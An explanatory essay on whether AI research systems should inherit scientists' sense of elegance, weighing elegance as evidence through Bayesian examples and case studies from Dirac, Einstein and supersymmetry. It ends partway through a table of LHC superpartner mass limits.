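# Should automated research systems inherit scientists' sense of elegance in choosing theories?

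## Elegance as a scientific heuristic and how a machine could acquire it

Scientists judge theories by how well they fit the evidence, and many also judge them by their beauty. Physicists praise Einstein's theory of gravity as elegant, mathematicians say the same of certain proofs, and some in both fields have treated beauty as a reason to believe a theory or conjecture. An aesthetic heuristic is a rule of thumb that favours a theory or conjecture for its elegance, simplicity, symmetry or a similar quality, beyond its fit to the evidence. AI systems that propose and rank hypotheses now need rules of thumb too, and scientists wrote or rated much of the material these systems learn from. Whether the systems should also inherit scientists' sense of elegance is an open question.

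Whether automated research systems should inherit scientists' sense of elegance has become a practical question because hypotheses are now easier to generate than to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay drawing on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes Co-Scientist, an AI agent that generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses. Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring.

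A laboratory can test five drugs, but not everything that automated research systems can suggest. The experiments behind *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares the research ideas of machines and people, involved more than 90,000 machine-written proposals in four areas of computing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed working scientists about AI's effect on their research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 41% of the 637 respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream, to stages such as physical experiments. The respondents came from online panels, which may over-represent heavy users of AI.

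Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that scientists exploring a new direction often asked it what to investigate. Answering that question draws on scientific taste, the ability to judge which ideas, problems or experiments are worth pursuing. A sense of elegance is one of the older parts of taste, which also includes non-aesthetic judgments such as whether an experiment is feasible.

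### What scientists call beautiful

Five qualities recur in discussions of elegance. Simplicity means having few parts, though Ivanova, in *Aesthetics in Science*, points out that physicists can count either fundamental laws or types of particle, and the two counts need not agree. Symmetry, in physics, means that a law stays the same under some change, such as a shift in time or a rotation. Unification means explaining apparently unrelated things with one account, as Newton did with the falling apple and the orbiting moon. Inevitability means that a theory's principles fix its details, so changing one piece would spoil the rest. Naturalness, a term from particle physics, means that a theory's constants don't need to cancel each other very precisely.

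None of these is quite the same as elegance. In *Simplicity and beauty*, Pruss (2016) compares the equations G = 8πT and G = (8 + π)T. Both combine the same two numbers in one operation, so they are equally simple, but Pruss finds the first much more elegant. Tastes also differ between fields and periods. Ivanova notes in *Aesthetic Values in Science* that the biologist Stephen Jay Gould found beauty in complex, unrepeatable contingencies. According to French and Ivanova's *Introduction to the Volume*, nobody praised theories for their symmetry before relativity.

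The qualities can also conflict within a single equation. Einstein's 1915 law of gravity is G = 8πT, in units that set the speed of light and Newton's constant to one. G describes the curvature of space and time, and T describes the energy and momentum of what is in them. Einstein wanted a universe that stayed the same size, which this equation did not seem to allow, so in 1917 he added a term, giving G + Λg = 8πT. Here g measures distances in space and time, and Λ is a number called the cosmological constant. Einstein regretted the addition when astronomers found that the universe is expanding.

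Weinberg (2005), in *Einstein's Mistakes*, argues that Einstein's real mistake was to regret introducing the cosmological constant, Λ. Einstein had derived general relativity from a principle, the equivalence of gravitation and inertia, and chosen the simplest equations compatible with it. The principle allows many more terms. Most would have no visible effect on the scale of planets and galaxies, but Λ would, and particle physicists have learned to expect any term their principles permit. Simplicity is therefore a reason to leave Λ out, but inevitability is a reason to include it, because nothing in the principles excludes it. A third criterion, naturalness, favors an enormous Λ, because calculations of quantum fluctuations suggest one and a small Λ requires huge contributions to cancel almost perfectly.

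In 1998 two teams measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is what a small positive Λ would produce. The finding favored keeping Λ in the equations, as inevitability required, over dropping it for simplicity, though physicists still cannot explain why its value is so small. Weinberg concludes that Occam's razor, the maxim of preferring the simpler explanation, should be applied to principles and not to equations. An instruction to a machine to "prefer elegant theories" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which kind of elegance is meant and at which level of the theory.

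### Generating, pursuing and accepting

Philosophers call this topic theory choice. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, complains that the phrase is ambiguous because it can refer to the theories scientists believe or to those they spend their time on. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished acceptance, which is believing a theory true or at least treating it as if it were, from pursuit, which is spending effort on it. Generation, which is producing candidate theories, comes before both.

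Scientists can pursue a theory without accepting it, and vice versa. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, their idea was well worth pursuing but not yet fit to accept, because most research favoured stomach acid as the cause. By contrast, the mathematician David Hilbert established a result that solved the main problems of the theory of invariants so thoroughly that it left little to pursue and marked the end of a research programme.

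Elegance has had defenders in all three roles. The mathematician Henri Poincaré defended its role in generating ideas. He thought that the mind blindly combines ideas and that aesthetic sensibility acts as a "delicate sieve", letting only the beautiful combinations through to consciousness. This use is the hardest to object to because, as the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held, the truth of an idea doesn't depend on whether its author dreamed it. Its drawback is that nobody gets to examine the combinations the sieve holds back.

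Elegance can be a reasonable guide to which theories to pursue, but only under some conditions. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023), a study of the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, argues that the "loveliness" of a theory's explanations can justify working on it, but not concluding that it is true. King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, describes conditions that favor pursuing inelegant models instead. Since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, experiments at CERN's particle collider near Geneva have found no elementary particle beyond those in the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, and no more powerful collider will be ready for decades. King argues that physicists are therefore right to work on ad hoc, narrow and complicated models, provided these are radically new or can be tested with existing equipment.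 Most of the attractive options have already been tried. King also rejects the idea that pursuing a theory means accepting it by a lower standard. If it did, the established theory would always win, and nobody could rationally start on a new one.

The disagreement is over whether elegance is a reason to accept a theory. Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote of mathematical forms of great simplicity and beauty that "we cannot help thinking that they are 'true'". *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), however, holds that simplicity should count towards acceptance only if a substantial argument justifies using it that way, whereas someone deciding what to pursue can use whatever virtues are available. Cabrera thinks that the quarrel over string theory, an elegant and so far untested theory of gravity and matter, arises largely because both critics and defenders treat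 reasons for working on the theory as reasons for believing it.

A ranked list from a machine can cause the same confusion. Co-Scientist's ranking of its hypotheses is useful as an order for testing them. But if the tests are slow or never happen, readers can easily treat the top hypothesis as the answer.

### Five ways a machine gets its taste

A machine can acquire preferences among theories by at least five routes, and a single system may combine several of them.

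- People write the rules by hand: Google DeepMind describes "skills", often simple text files that tell an agent how to perform a task, and a preference for simple hypotheses fits into such a file as easily as a laboratory procedure does.
- The machine learns from human texts, so that the judgments scientists put into papers and textbooks reach it along with the facts.
- Developers train it on human verdicts, which in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) are citations and in *TIGER* (2026) are one researcher's own ratings of candidate ideas.
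- People select among its outputs: Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, envisages scientists choosing which experiments to pursue, and an AI system in that position gets results only for the ideas its users liked.
- The machine learns from results, as when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes candidate algorithms, scores them, keeps the best and breeds new ones from the survivors.

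Rules, texts, verdicts and selection all pass on human preferences, so they produce inherited taste. Learning from results can produce divergent taste, meaning preferences that differ from those of human scientists, but it won't necessarily do so, because people still decide what the score measures. The outcome also depends on the field. In mathematics and programming, as Zitnik observes, a computer can check a candidate almost at once and at negligible cost. In biomedicine, results are late, few and noisy, so a system has far less to learn from, and developers are most tempted to fall back on human opinion.

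### What elegance must do to count as evidence

Elegance is evidence for a theory only if true theories are elegant more often than false ones. Examples of elegant true theories don't establish this, because false theories may be elegant just as often.

A worked example with invented numbers makes the condition exact. Suppose that one in ten of the theories in some field is true. For a theory picked at random the prior, which is the probability one gives it before considering the evidence in question, is then 10%. Suppose also that experts judge 60% of the true theories elegant and 30% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 theories the counts are these:

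| | Judged elegant | Judged inelegant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| False | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| All | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

Of the 330 elegant theories, 60 are true, so learning that a theory is elegant raises the probability that it is true from 10% to about 18%. Learning that it is inelegant lowers the probability to about 6%. The calculation is quicker with odds, which start at 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the rate of elegance among true theories divided by the rate among false ones, or 60%/30% = 2. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 2 to 9, or about 18%.

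With these numbers, elegance is a decent guide to which theories to test but a poor reason to accept one. A laboratory that tests the elegant theories first will find a true one about every five or six tests, compared with one in ten if it picks at random. But an elegant theory is still more than four times as likely to be false as true, and a laboratory that tests only elegant theories will miss 40 of the 100 true ones.

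The likelihood ratio depends on which theories are in the pool. Suppose theorists publish every elegant proposal but only one in ten of the inelegant ones. Among published theories, 60 of the 64 true ones are then elegant (94%), and so are 270 of the 333 false ones (81%), so the ratio falls from 2 to less than 1.2. If theorists publish only elegant proposals, both rates are 100%, the ratio is 1, and a reader can't use elegance to distinguish true published theories from false ones. A published theory then has an 18% chance of being true, which already takes its elegance into account. A reader who doubles the odds again because the theory is elegant counts the same evidence twice and arrives at 31%.

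Physicists do use beauty to filter which theories to pursue. In *Examples of Beauty and Truth in Science*, an interview from Why Are We Here, the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek recalls a search for new physical laws in which "we focussed on equations that were beautiful". They did so partly for practical reasons, since the calculations were hard and there was too little experimental information to sort out complicated theories. They planned to guess a beautiful description, work out its consequences and check them before accepting it. This is a sensible way to decide what to pursue, but the success of such a search cannot show that elegant theories do better than inelegant ones, because the search excluded the inelegant ones from the start.

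Hindsight also distorts the count. Scientists may come to find a kind of theory beautiful because it has succeeded, which the philosopher James McAllister calls aesthetic induction. If so, more of the true theories will seem elegant now than did when scientists were choosing among them. A fair count would use judgments made before the outcome was known and would include theories that failed. One of these came a couple of years after Einstein's theory appeared, when the mathematician Hermann Weyl unified gravity and electromagnetism by adding a new symmetry at each point in space. PBS Space Time's *The Truth About Beauty in Physics* describes Weyl's theory as simple, elegant and wrong. Physicists later moved his symmetry into quantum mechanics, where it became a foundation of modern particle physics. The theory therefore counts as a failure if elegance is used to decide which theories to accept,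 but as a success if it is used to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

An AI system trained on the published literature can learn what scientists find elegant, but it will have much more trouble learning whether elegant theories are more likely to be true. Theorists, referees and editors have already filtered that literature, so it contains too few inelegant theories that anybody tested. Machines could supply some of the missing cases, at least in mathematics, where a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, however clumsy the proof is. In biology or chemistry, somebody would have to give up laboratory time to test ideas that scientists find unappealing.

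## Paul Dirac's pursuit of mathematical beauty

Paul Dirac (1902–1984) was a British physicist and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the atomic scale. He strongly advocated the view that beautiful equations are likely to be true. In *Dirac and the Aesthetic Evaluation of Theories*, McAllister recounts that when Dirac was asked for his philosophy of physics in Moscow in 1955, he wrote on a blackboard that physical laws should have mathematical beauty. Defenders of beauty often cite his equation for the electron, which led to the discovery of antimatter. His career is also useful evidence because he published ideas that failed, so readers can count them alongside his successes.

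### The electron equation

In the mid-1920s, physicists observed twice as many possible states for electrons in atoms as quantum mechanics predicted. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit explained the doubling by supposing that the electron has a spin with only two possible values. Wolfgang Pauli and Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, then added spin to the theory as an extra assumption. In *The Quantum Theory of the Electron*, Dirac (1928) asked why the electron should spin when a simple point charge would do. He suspected that the doubling would follow without extra assumptions once the theory was complete.

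Dirac required his equation to agree with special relativity, which treats space and time alike. He also required it to fit the general rules of quantum mechanics, under which a particle's state now determines its state later. Those rules allow the energy to appear only to the first power. In relativity, however, the energy E of a free particle depends on its momentum p and mass m through E² = p² + m², in units that set the speed of light to one. The Klein–Gordon equation, which several physicists had already found, used this formula directly and so contained E². Dirac wanted E alone, and because relativity treats energy and momentum alike, the three components of momentum also had to appear to the first power:

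E = α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + βm

Squaring the right-hand side has to give p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + m². That works only if each of the four coefficients squares to 1 and the cross terms cancel (for example, α₁α₂ + α₂α₁ = 0). Ordinary numbers can't satisfy this, because α₁α₂ and α₂α₁ would be equal, and their sum would be zero only if one coefficient were zero. Matrices, which are square tables of numbers, can satisfy it, because their order matters in multiplication. Pauli had used three suitable two-by-two matrices for spin, but no fourth exists, so Dirac moved to four-by-four matrices. The wave function, which describes the electron's state, then needed four components.

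Spin followed from this algebra. When Dirac added an electromagnetic field, the electron behaved like a small magnet of exactly the strength that Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit had assumed. *The Genesis of Dirac's Relativistic Theory of Electrons* (Kragh, 1981) quotes Dirac's later recollection that this was a great surprise, though Kragh treats such recollections with caution. Kragh notes that the equation at first explained only experimental facts that earlier theories had already covered. Its advantage was needing no special assumption about spin.

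It is less clear that Dirac's sense of beauty led him to the right equation. According to Kragh, the Klein–Gordon equation also had a beautiful, symmetric form that appealed to many theorists, and Niels Bohr told Dirac that Oskar Klein had already solved the problem. Both Klein's equation and Dirac's were elegant, but Dirac rejected Klein's because it broke the general rules of quantum mechanics, which were already established.

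Dirac's equation also had solutions with negative energy, which he set aside in 1928. He later proposed that electrons already fill almost all the negative-energy states, and that an empty one, or "hole", would look like a particle with positive charge. He took the holes to be protons, which avoided adding a new particle. Other theorists then showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, whereas a proton is about 1,800 times heavier. Dirac (1931), in *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field*, abandoned the proton interpretation and predicted an "anti-electron". Carl Anderson found this particle, now called the positron, in cosmic rays in 1932, though he had not set out to test the prediction.

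This became the standard evidence for beauty because the equation came before the discovery. Dirac chose the equation on mathematical grounds, and it contained something he didn't want that turned out to exist. He could not have fitted it to the positron, because nobody had identified one yet. But he also wanted few kinds of particle, and that aesthetic preference led him to defend the wrong one for more than a year.

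### Beauty before simplicity

Dirac's biographer Graham Farmelo holds that Dirac did not set out his principle of beauty until 1939, a decade after his best work, according to the Royal Society's talk summary *Paul Dirac and the religion of mathematical beauty* (2011). The electron equation therefore does not count as a success for a rule Dirac had announced in advance.

Dirac (1939), in *The Relation between Mathematics and Physics*, argued that relativity had made simplicity an inadequate guide. Newton's law of gravitation is a very simple equation, while Einstein's requires elaborate mathematics just to write down. Dirac said physicists accepted Einstein's theory anyway because of its great mathematical beauty, which he thought nobody could define. He concluded that physicists should still consider simplicity, but beauty must take precedence when the two conflict.

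Dirac then recommended choosing a beautiful branch of mathematics, developing it, and looking for a physical meaning along the way. He admitted that nobody had yet applied this method successfully. Pascual Jordan had tried, using an algebra in which (ab)c can differ from a(bc), and had failed. Dirac remarked that one would rather expect this, since such algebra is not specially beautiful. If one can always explain a failure by saying that the mathematics was not beautiful enough, no result can count against the method.

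In that lecture Dirac made one guess that later work could check, though it was about mathematics rather than nature. Physics uses four dimensions, counting time, but mathematicians found other numbers of dimensions about equally interesting. Dirac suggested that four might prove far more interesting than the rest. It was a good guess, because in the 1980s mathematicians discovered that four is the only number of dimensions in which ordinary flat space allows more than one version of calculus.

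In *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963), Dirac wrote that beauty in one's equations matters more than agreement with experiment. He supported this with a story he had heard from Erwin Schrödinger. Schrödinger first found the Klein–Gordon equation, applied it to hydrogen, got the wrong answer and put the work aside for some months. He then published a rougher equation that ignored relativity and fitted the data. Dirac concluded that Schrödinger should have trusted the beautiful equation, since it disagreed with experiment only because it left out the electron's spin, which nobody yet knew about.

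The story supports the opposite moral at least as well. The Klein–Gordon equation is wrong for an electron because it describes particles without spin. Kragh quotes a 1926 letter in which Schrödinger explained that he had not published the calculation because the result showed him that something was still missing. He was right, and he knew it from the experiment. Dirac also recounts that Werner Heisenberg, working closely from measurements of atomic spectra, reached quantum mechanics shortly before Schrödinger reached it by looking for a beautiful equation.

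### Quantum electrodynamics, magnetic poles and large numbers

Quantum electrodynamics (QED) is the theory of how light and charged particles interact. Dirac helped found it in 1927, but its calculations soon produced infinite answers. In the late 1940s Richard Feynman, Julian Schwinger and others developed a remedy called renormalisation. The equations start with an electron of mass m, and the electron's interaction with its own field adds a correction, Δm. Experimenters can only measure the total, m + Δm, so theorists insert the measured total and don't need the separate values. Dirac agreed that this would be quite correct if Δm were finite, but it is infinite.

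Dirac never accepted the procedure. Fu recounts in *Beauty Leads to Truth* that when Freeman Dyson asked him about the new theory in 1950, Dirac replied that he might have thought it correct if it had not been so ugly. In 1963 he called the theory's agreement with experiment a fluke. He compared the theory to Bohr's early model of the atom, which gave good answers for hydrogen from a mistaken picture.

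Dirac's 1928 equation gives the strength of the electron's magnetism as exactly 2, in the usual units, while the measured value is about 2.00232. Renormalised QED, which Dirac found ugly, accounts for the difference. The agreement between theory and measurement has since improved to about one part in a trillion.

Fu partly defends Dirac by reading his complaint of "ugliness" as a worry about mathematical inconsistency. Feynman shared that worry and called renormalisation a "dippy process", but he went on using it. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson's work made the infinities less mysterious by showing that they arise from the unnecessary assumption that a theory holds at arbitrarily short distances. Dirac was probably right that QED is not a final theory, but that was a reason to look for a better one, not to dismiss its predictions as luck. He did look for one, and in 1963 he described a new kind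 of ether, discrete lines of electric force, and an electron of finite size. He admitted that he did not have much hope for any of these ideas, and none became a working theory.

Another miss, the single magnetic pole, comes from the same 1931 paper as the anti-electron. Cutting a magnet in two produces two smaller magnets, each with a north and a south pole, and nobody has isolated a single pole. Dirac found that quantum mechanics nevertheless permits one. A wave function has a phase, which resembles the position of a clock hand, and a whole number of extra turns makes no observable difference. Dirac showed that these extra turns allow single poles, provided that their strength g and the electron's charge e satisfy eg = nħc/2, where n is a whole number, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light.

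The idea is appealing because if even one such pole exists, every electric charge must be a multiple of a basic unit, which physicists observe and could not otherwise explain. Eddington (1931), who refereed the paper, thought the new part was unlikely to lead anywhere but recommended publication (*Referee's report by Arthur Stanley Eddington*). According to the encyclopedia entry *Dirac, Paul*, Dirac believed that poles would exist somewhere because no theoretical reason ruled them out. Physicists have searched for them in rocks, cosmic rays and particle colliders. A detector at Stanford recorded one candidate in 1982, but nobody has repeated the result.

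Theory supported one of the two 1931 predictions more firmly than the other. Dirac's equation contained the negative-energy states, so he had to find some interpretation for them. Quantum mechanics allows magnetic poles but does not require them. The idea has still been worth studying, since later theories that unify the forces also predict poles. But in 95 years, no experiment has supported treating the idea's elegance as a reason to believe that poles exist.

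The large-numbers hypothesis, which Dirac proposed in 1937, fared worse. The electric attraction between a proton and an electron is roughly 10³⁹ times their gravitational attraction, and the age of the universe, measured in a natural atomic unit of time, also came to roughly 10³⁹. Dirac refused to treat this as a coincidence. In 1939 he even speculated that the whole history of the universe might correspond to properties of the whole numbers, and he was still working on versions of the hypothesis in the 1970s. For the two numbers to stay equal as the universe ages, gravity has to weaken, by about one part in 14 billion each year if we use the modern age of the universe. Astronomers who time laser pulses reflected from the moon have shown that any change is smaller than one part in a trillion a year.

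### Mirror symmetry and the weak force

Insisting on one kind of elegance can also suppress an idea that is elegant in another way. In Dirac's equation, the fourth matrix, β, multiplies the mass. A massless particle needs only three matrices, so Pauli's two-by-two matrices are enough, and the wave function has two components instead of four. Hermann Weyl published this simpler equation in 1929.

Weyl's equation describes particles that spin in only one sense around their direction of motion, like screws that all have a left-handed thread. Their mirror images would be right-handed particles, which the equation does not include. Physicists assumed that the laws of nature must be the same in a mirror, so Pauli dismissed the equation in 1933.

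In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested mirror symmetry for the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues lined up the spins of cobalt nuclei at very low temperature and found that more electrons came out opposite to the spin than along it. A mirror image of the experiment would show the reverse, so the weak force violates the symmetry. In 1957 theorists revived Weyl's equation to describe the neutrino, a very light particle that the weak force produces. Neutrinos later turned out to have a little mass, so the equation is only approximate for them, but two-component particles of Weyl's kind remain building blocks of the Standard Model.

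The astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar cited the episode as a case in which Weyl's aesthetic instinct was right. But Pauli had objected on grounds of symmetry, which physicists also consider beautiful, and his objection prevailed for more than two decades. Physicists had good evidence that other forces obeyed mirror symmetry, and they assumed without evidence that the weak force did too.

The V−A theory, which followed almost at once, is better evidence for trusting elegance. Theorists were considering five mathematical forms for the weak force, including vector (V) and axial vector (A). George Sudarshan and Robert Marshak, and separately Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann, proposed a single combination for every weak decay, V minus A, which involves only the left-handed part of each particle. Several experiments contradicted it, including one on the decay of helium-6. Another had found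 no sign of pions, which are short-lived particles, decaying into electrons at the rate the theory required. Both pairs of theorists published anyway and suggested that the experiments were wrong. Within about two years, new measurements on helium-6 agreed with the theory, and physicists at CERN had found the missing pion decay.

McAllister gives the general argument for letting beauty count in such a case. An experiment tests a theory together with other assumptions, for example about the apparatus, so a bad result does not show which of them is false. Scientists need some further criterion to decide what to doubt. That is true, but it doesn't show that the criterion should be beauty, and McAllister grants that Dirac never systematically justified the choice. The V−A theorists also had reasons besides beauty to doubt some of the experiments, because the results conflicted and no single form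 could fit them all. They could name the measurements that needed repeating, whereas Dirac's complaint about QED gave experimenters nothing to check.

### Counting the failures

Stories like these are a poor basis for deciding whether elegance is evidence of truth, because people choose them after learning how they ended. If physicists had 2,000 elegant ideas in a century and only 1% were right, there would still be 20 stories of elegant ideas that succeeded, even if inelegant ideas were right just as often. Most of the other 1,980 would never reach a lecture or a textbook, and nobody has counted how many elegant ideas have actually failed.

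Retelling can even make an unconfirmed prediction look like part of a successful one. CERN's timeline entry *Paul Dirac predicts the positron* quotes Dirac's 1931 remark that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it", but he was writing about magnetic poles.

Dirac's own record gives a small count of his judgments of beauty, including failures. In fairness to him, the count should also include a theory whose ugliness he took as a warning. In a 1967 letter that McAllister quotes, Dirac told Heisenberg that the basic equation of Heisenberg's proposed theory of matter lacked sufficient mathematical beauty. The theory did fail, although Pauli, who had worked on it with Heisenberg, had already abandoned it in 1958. The table leaves out general relativity and Jordan's algebra because Dirac already knew how they had fared when he judged their beauty.

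| Dirac's judgment | Evidence has supported it | Evidence has not supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Beautiful | The 1928 electron equation | Magnetic poles; the large-numbers hypothesis |
| Not beautiful enough | Renormalised QED | Heisenberg's theory of matter |

Dirac found one of the two successful theories beautiful, and two of the three unsuccessful ones. Taken literally, that is a likelihood ratio of 0.75, which would make beauty slight evidence against a theory. But the discovery of a magnetic monopole would raise the ratio to 1.33. Five cases, all famous, can't settle the matter. Fu quotes McAllister's later verdict that there is little evidence that any branch of science has yet identified aesthetic properties that go with empirical success.

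Dirac wrote that general relativity inspires an overpowering belief in its foundations, quite independent of its agreement with observation. Many physicists claim less for beauty. In *Lost in Math?*, a review of a book that blames the pursuit of beauty for leading physics astray, Butterfield (2019) argues that those who appeal to beauty treat it only as a fallible guide, shaped by what has worked before.

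### Einstein's two periods

Dirac thought that Einstein had found general relativity by looking only for beautiful equations. McAllister notes that Chandrasekhar doubted this, and experiment did influence the work at important points. Einstein's starting principle, the equivalence of gravitation and inertia, rests on the observation that all bodies fall at the same rate, which physicists had tested very precisely. He also wanted to explain why Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). An earlier version of his theory gave only 18 arcseconds, while the final version, in November 1915, gave 43.

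From the 1920s until his death in 1955, Einstein looked for a theory to unify gravity with electromagnetism. He tried a fifth dimension, several new geometries and several generalisations of his 1915 equations. One attempt made headlines in 1929, and Pauli predicted that Einstein would soon give it up, which he did within about three years. None led to a confirmed prediction. Einstein had no new principle as well tested as the equivalence principle, and no anomaly like the one in Mercury's orbit to check his equations against. He also paid little attention to the nuclear forces, which physicists were discovering at the time.

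Einstein's taste in equations had not changed much, so taste alone can't explain why he succeeded in one period and failed in the other. But he came to rely on that taste more. In a 1933 Oxford lecture, he said that experience justified the belief that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas, and he offered his own work as support. The historian Jeroen van Dongen argues that Einstein by then remembered the discovery of general relativity as more purely mathematical than it had been, and that this memory helped him justify the search for a unified theory.

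## Supersymmetry and the search for a natural theory

Einstein pursued his unified theory with few collaborators, so physics lost little besides his own time when it failed. Supersymmetry, a theory that roughly doubles the number of elementary particles, has occupied a large part of particle physics since the 1980s. Many physicists find it beautiful, but their main reason for expecting to see it in experiments was naturalness, the requirement that a theory's constants not have to cancel very precisely. Critics regard naturalness as an aesthetic heuristic that misled a whole field, while its defenders say it is a physical principle that has little to do with taste.

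### Why the Higgs boson seems too light

The Higgs boson belongs to the field that gives other elementary particles their mass. Physicists discovered it at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its mass is 125 GeV. A GeV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass, and a proton has a mass of about 1 GeV.

In quantum theory, empty space is full of brief fluctuations in every field. The Higgs boson interacts with these fluctuations, and they change the square of its mass:

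m² = m₀² + δm², where δm² is roughly (α/4π)Λ²

Here m₀² is a starting value that the theory does not determine, and α is the strength of the interaction. The cutoff, Λ, is the highest energy at which the theory holds (it is unrelated to the cosmological constant, which has the same symbol). Higher-energy fluctuations contribute more, so the correction grows with the square of the cutoff.

The Standard Model leaves out gravity, so it must fail by about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes as important as the other forces between particles. If nothing new appears before then, and we ignore the factor α/4π, the correction to m² is about 10³⁸ GeV². The measured value of m² is (125 GeV)², or about 1.6 × 10⁴ GeV², so the starting value has to cancel the correction to about one part in 10³⁴. Including α/4π lowers the 10³⁴ by a few powers of ten. Published figures also vary with the cutoff and with whether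 they are based on masses or squared masses.

Physicists call this the hierarchy problem. It doesn't contradict any measurement, because experimenters can measure only the total mass, as with the electron in quantum electrodynamics. Other particles don't have this problem. For example, the correction to the electron's mass is proportional to that mass, so a light electron stays light. The Higgs boson has no spin, and the Standard Model contains no symmetry that protects its mass in this way.

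### How supersymmetry removes the cancellation

Supersymmetry gives every known particle a superpartner whose spin differs by half a unit. Particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons and quarks, have partners with whole-number spin, and vice versa. The two kinds contribute to the Higgs mass with opposite signs, and partners interact with the Higgs boson equally strongly, so the parts that grow with the square of the cutoff Λ cancel exactly, whatever the value of Λ.

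If supersymmetry were perfect, each superpartner would have the same mass as its ordinary partner, and physicists would have found them all long ago. The superpartners must therefore be heavier, so their contributions to the squared Higgs mass do not fully cancel those of their partners. Constantin, Kraml and Mahmoudi (2025), in *The LHC has ruled out Supersymmetry – really?*, give the remainder as about (α/4π) times the difference between the squared masses of the partners. If α/4π is 1/100, a superpartner of 1,000 GeV (1 TeV) contributes about 10,000 GeV², less than the measured squared Higgs mass of about 16,000 GeV². A superpartner of 10 TeV contributes about a million GeV², and the theory again needs a cancellation, to about one part in 60. This is why physicists expected superpartners at around 1 TeV. The argument applies most strongly to the top squark, the partner of the top quark,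 because the top quark affects the Higgs mass the most.

Supersymmetry had other attractions. Its lightest new particle could make up dark matter. In the simplest supersymmetric model, the strengths of three forces converge on a single value at an energy of about 10¹⁶ GeV, which they don't quite do in the Standard Model. Theorists hadn't introduced supersymmetry for either purpose, so these results seemed like the unplanned successes that physicists call elegant.

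### A measure of fine-tuning

In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed a way to measure how delicate a theory's cancellations are. They used the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force, which gets its mass of 91 GeV from the Higgs field. Their measure is the percentage change in the square of the Z mass when one of the theory's parameters, p, changes by 1%. They take the parameter with the largest effect:

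Δ = max |∂ log m_Z² / ∂ log p|

In the simplest supersymmetric model, to a good approximation, m_Z²/2 = A − μ², where m_Z is the mass of the Z boson. The number A comes from the breaking of supersymmetry, and μ sets the mass of the higgsinos, the superpartners of the Higgs boson. Since m_Z²/2 is about 4,160 GeV², choosing μ fixes A at about μ² + 4,160 GeV². m_Z² is more sensitive to A than to any other parameter, and Δ, which measures this sensitivity, is A divided by 4,160 GeV².

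| μ (GeV) | μ² (GeV²) | A required (GeV²) | Δ | Z mass if A were 1% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40,000 | 44,160 | 11 | 96 GeV |
| 350 | 122,500 | 126,660 | 30 | 104 GeV |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,004,160 | 241 | 169 GeV |

With light higgsinos, a 1% change in A hardly matters. With higgsinos at 1 TeV, it nearly doubles the Z mass.

The formula is exact, but it doesn't determine how large Δ may be before a theory counts as unnatural. Barbieri and Giudice allowed a maximum of 10. Zhang (2025), in *SUSY Prospects at the HL-LHC*, uses a related measure with a maximum of 30. Under that limit, top squarks can weigh up to 3 TeV, and gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, can weigh up to 6 TeV.

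### What the Large Hadron Collider found

Physicists at CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose experiments, "greeted the first data with high expectations", according to the review *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025). In 2001 the theorist Gordon Kane had written that superpartner masses "cannot be very much larger than the Z-boson mass" if the whole approach was valid. Constantin and colleagues cite analyses from 2007 and 2008 that combined earlier measurements and put the superpartner masses at or below about 1 TeV, within reach of the collider's first runs.

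The first bad sign was the Higgs boson's mass of 125 GeV. In the simplest supersymmetric model, that mass can't exceed the Z boson's 91 GeV before quantum corrections. Raising it to 125 GeV requires either top squarks averaging about 3 TeV or a special mixture of the two kinds of top squark, but naturalness requires light top squarks.

The searches found no superpartners. In most versions of the theory, collisions produce superpartners in pairs, and each decays into ordinary particles plus the lightest superpartner, which escapes undetected. Physicists therefore look for collisions in which momentum seems to be missing. The table gives the limits in D'Onofrio and Moortgat's *Supersymmetry, Part II (Experiment)* (2025), a chapter of the 2026 edition of the field's standard reference work. The last two rows come from the CMS Collaboration's *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production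 in final states* (2026), which looked for events with two charged leptons (electrons or muons).

| Superpartner | Masses excluded up to | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gluino | 2.3–2.4 TeV | No limit if the lightest superpartner is heavier than about 1.2–1.6 TeV |
| Squarks, partners of the lighter quarks | 1.9 TeV | Assumes eight squarks of equal mass; 1.3 TeV for a single squark |
| Top squark | 1.3 TeV | No limit if the lightest superpartner is heavier than about 0.7 TeV |
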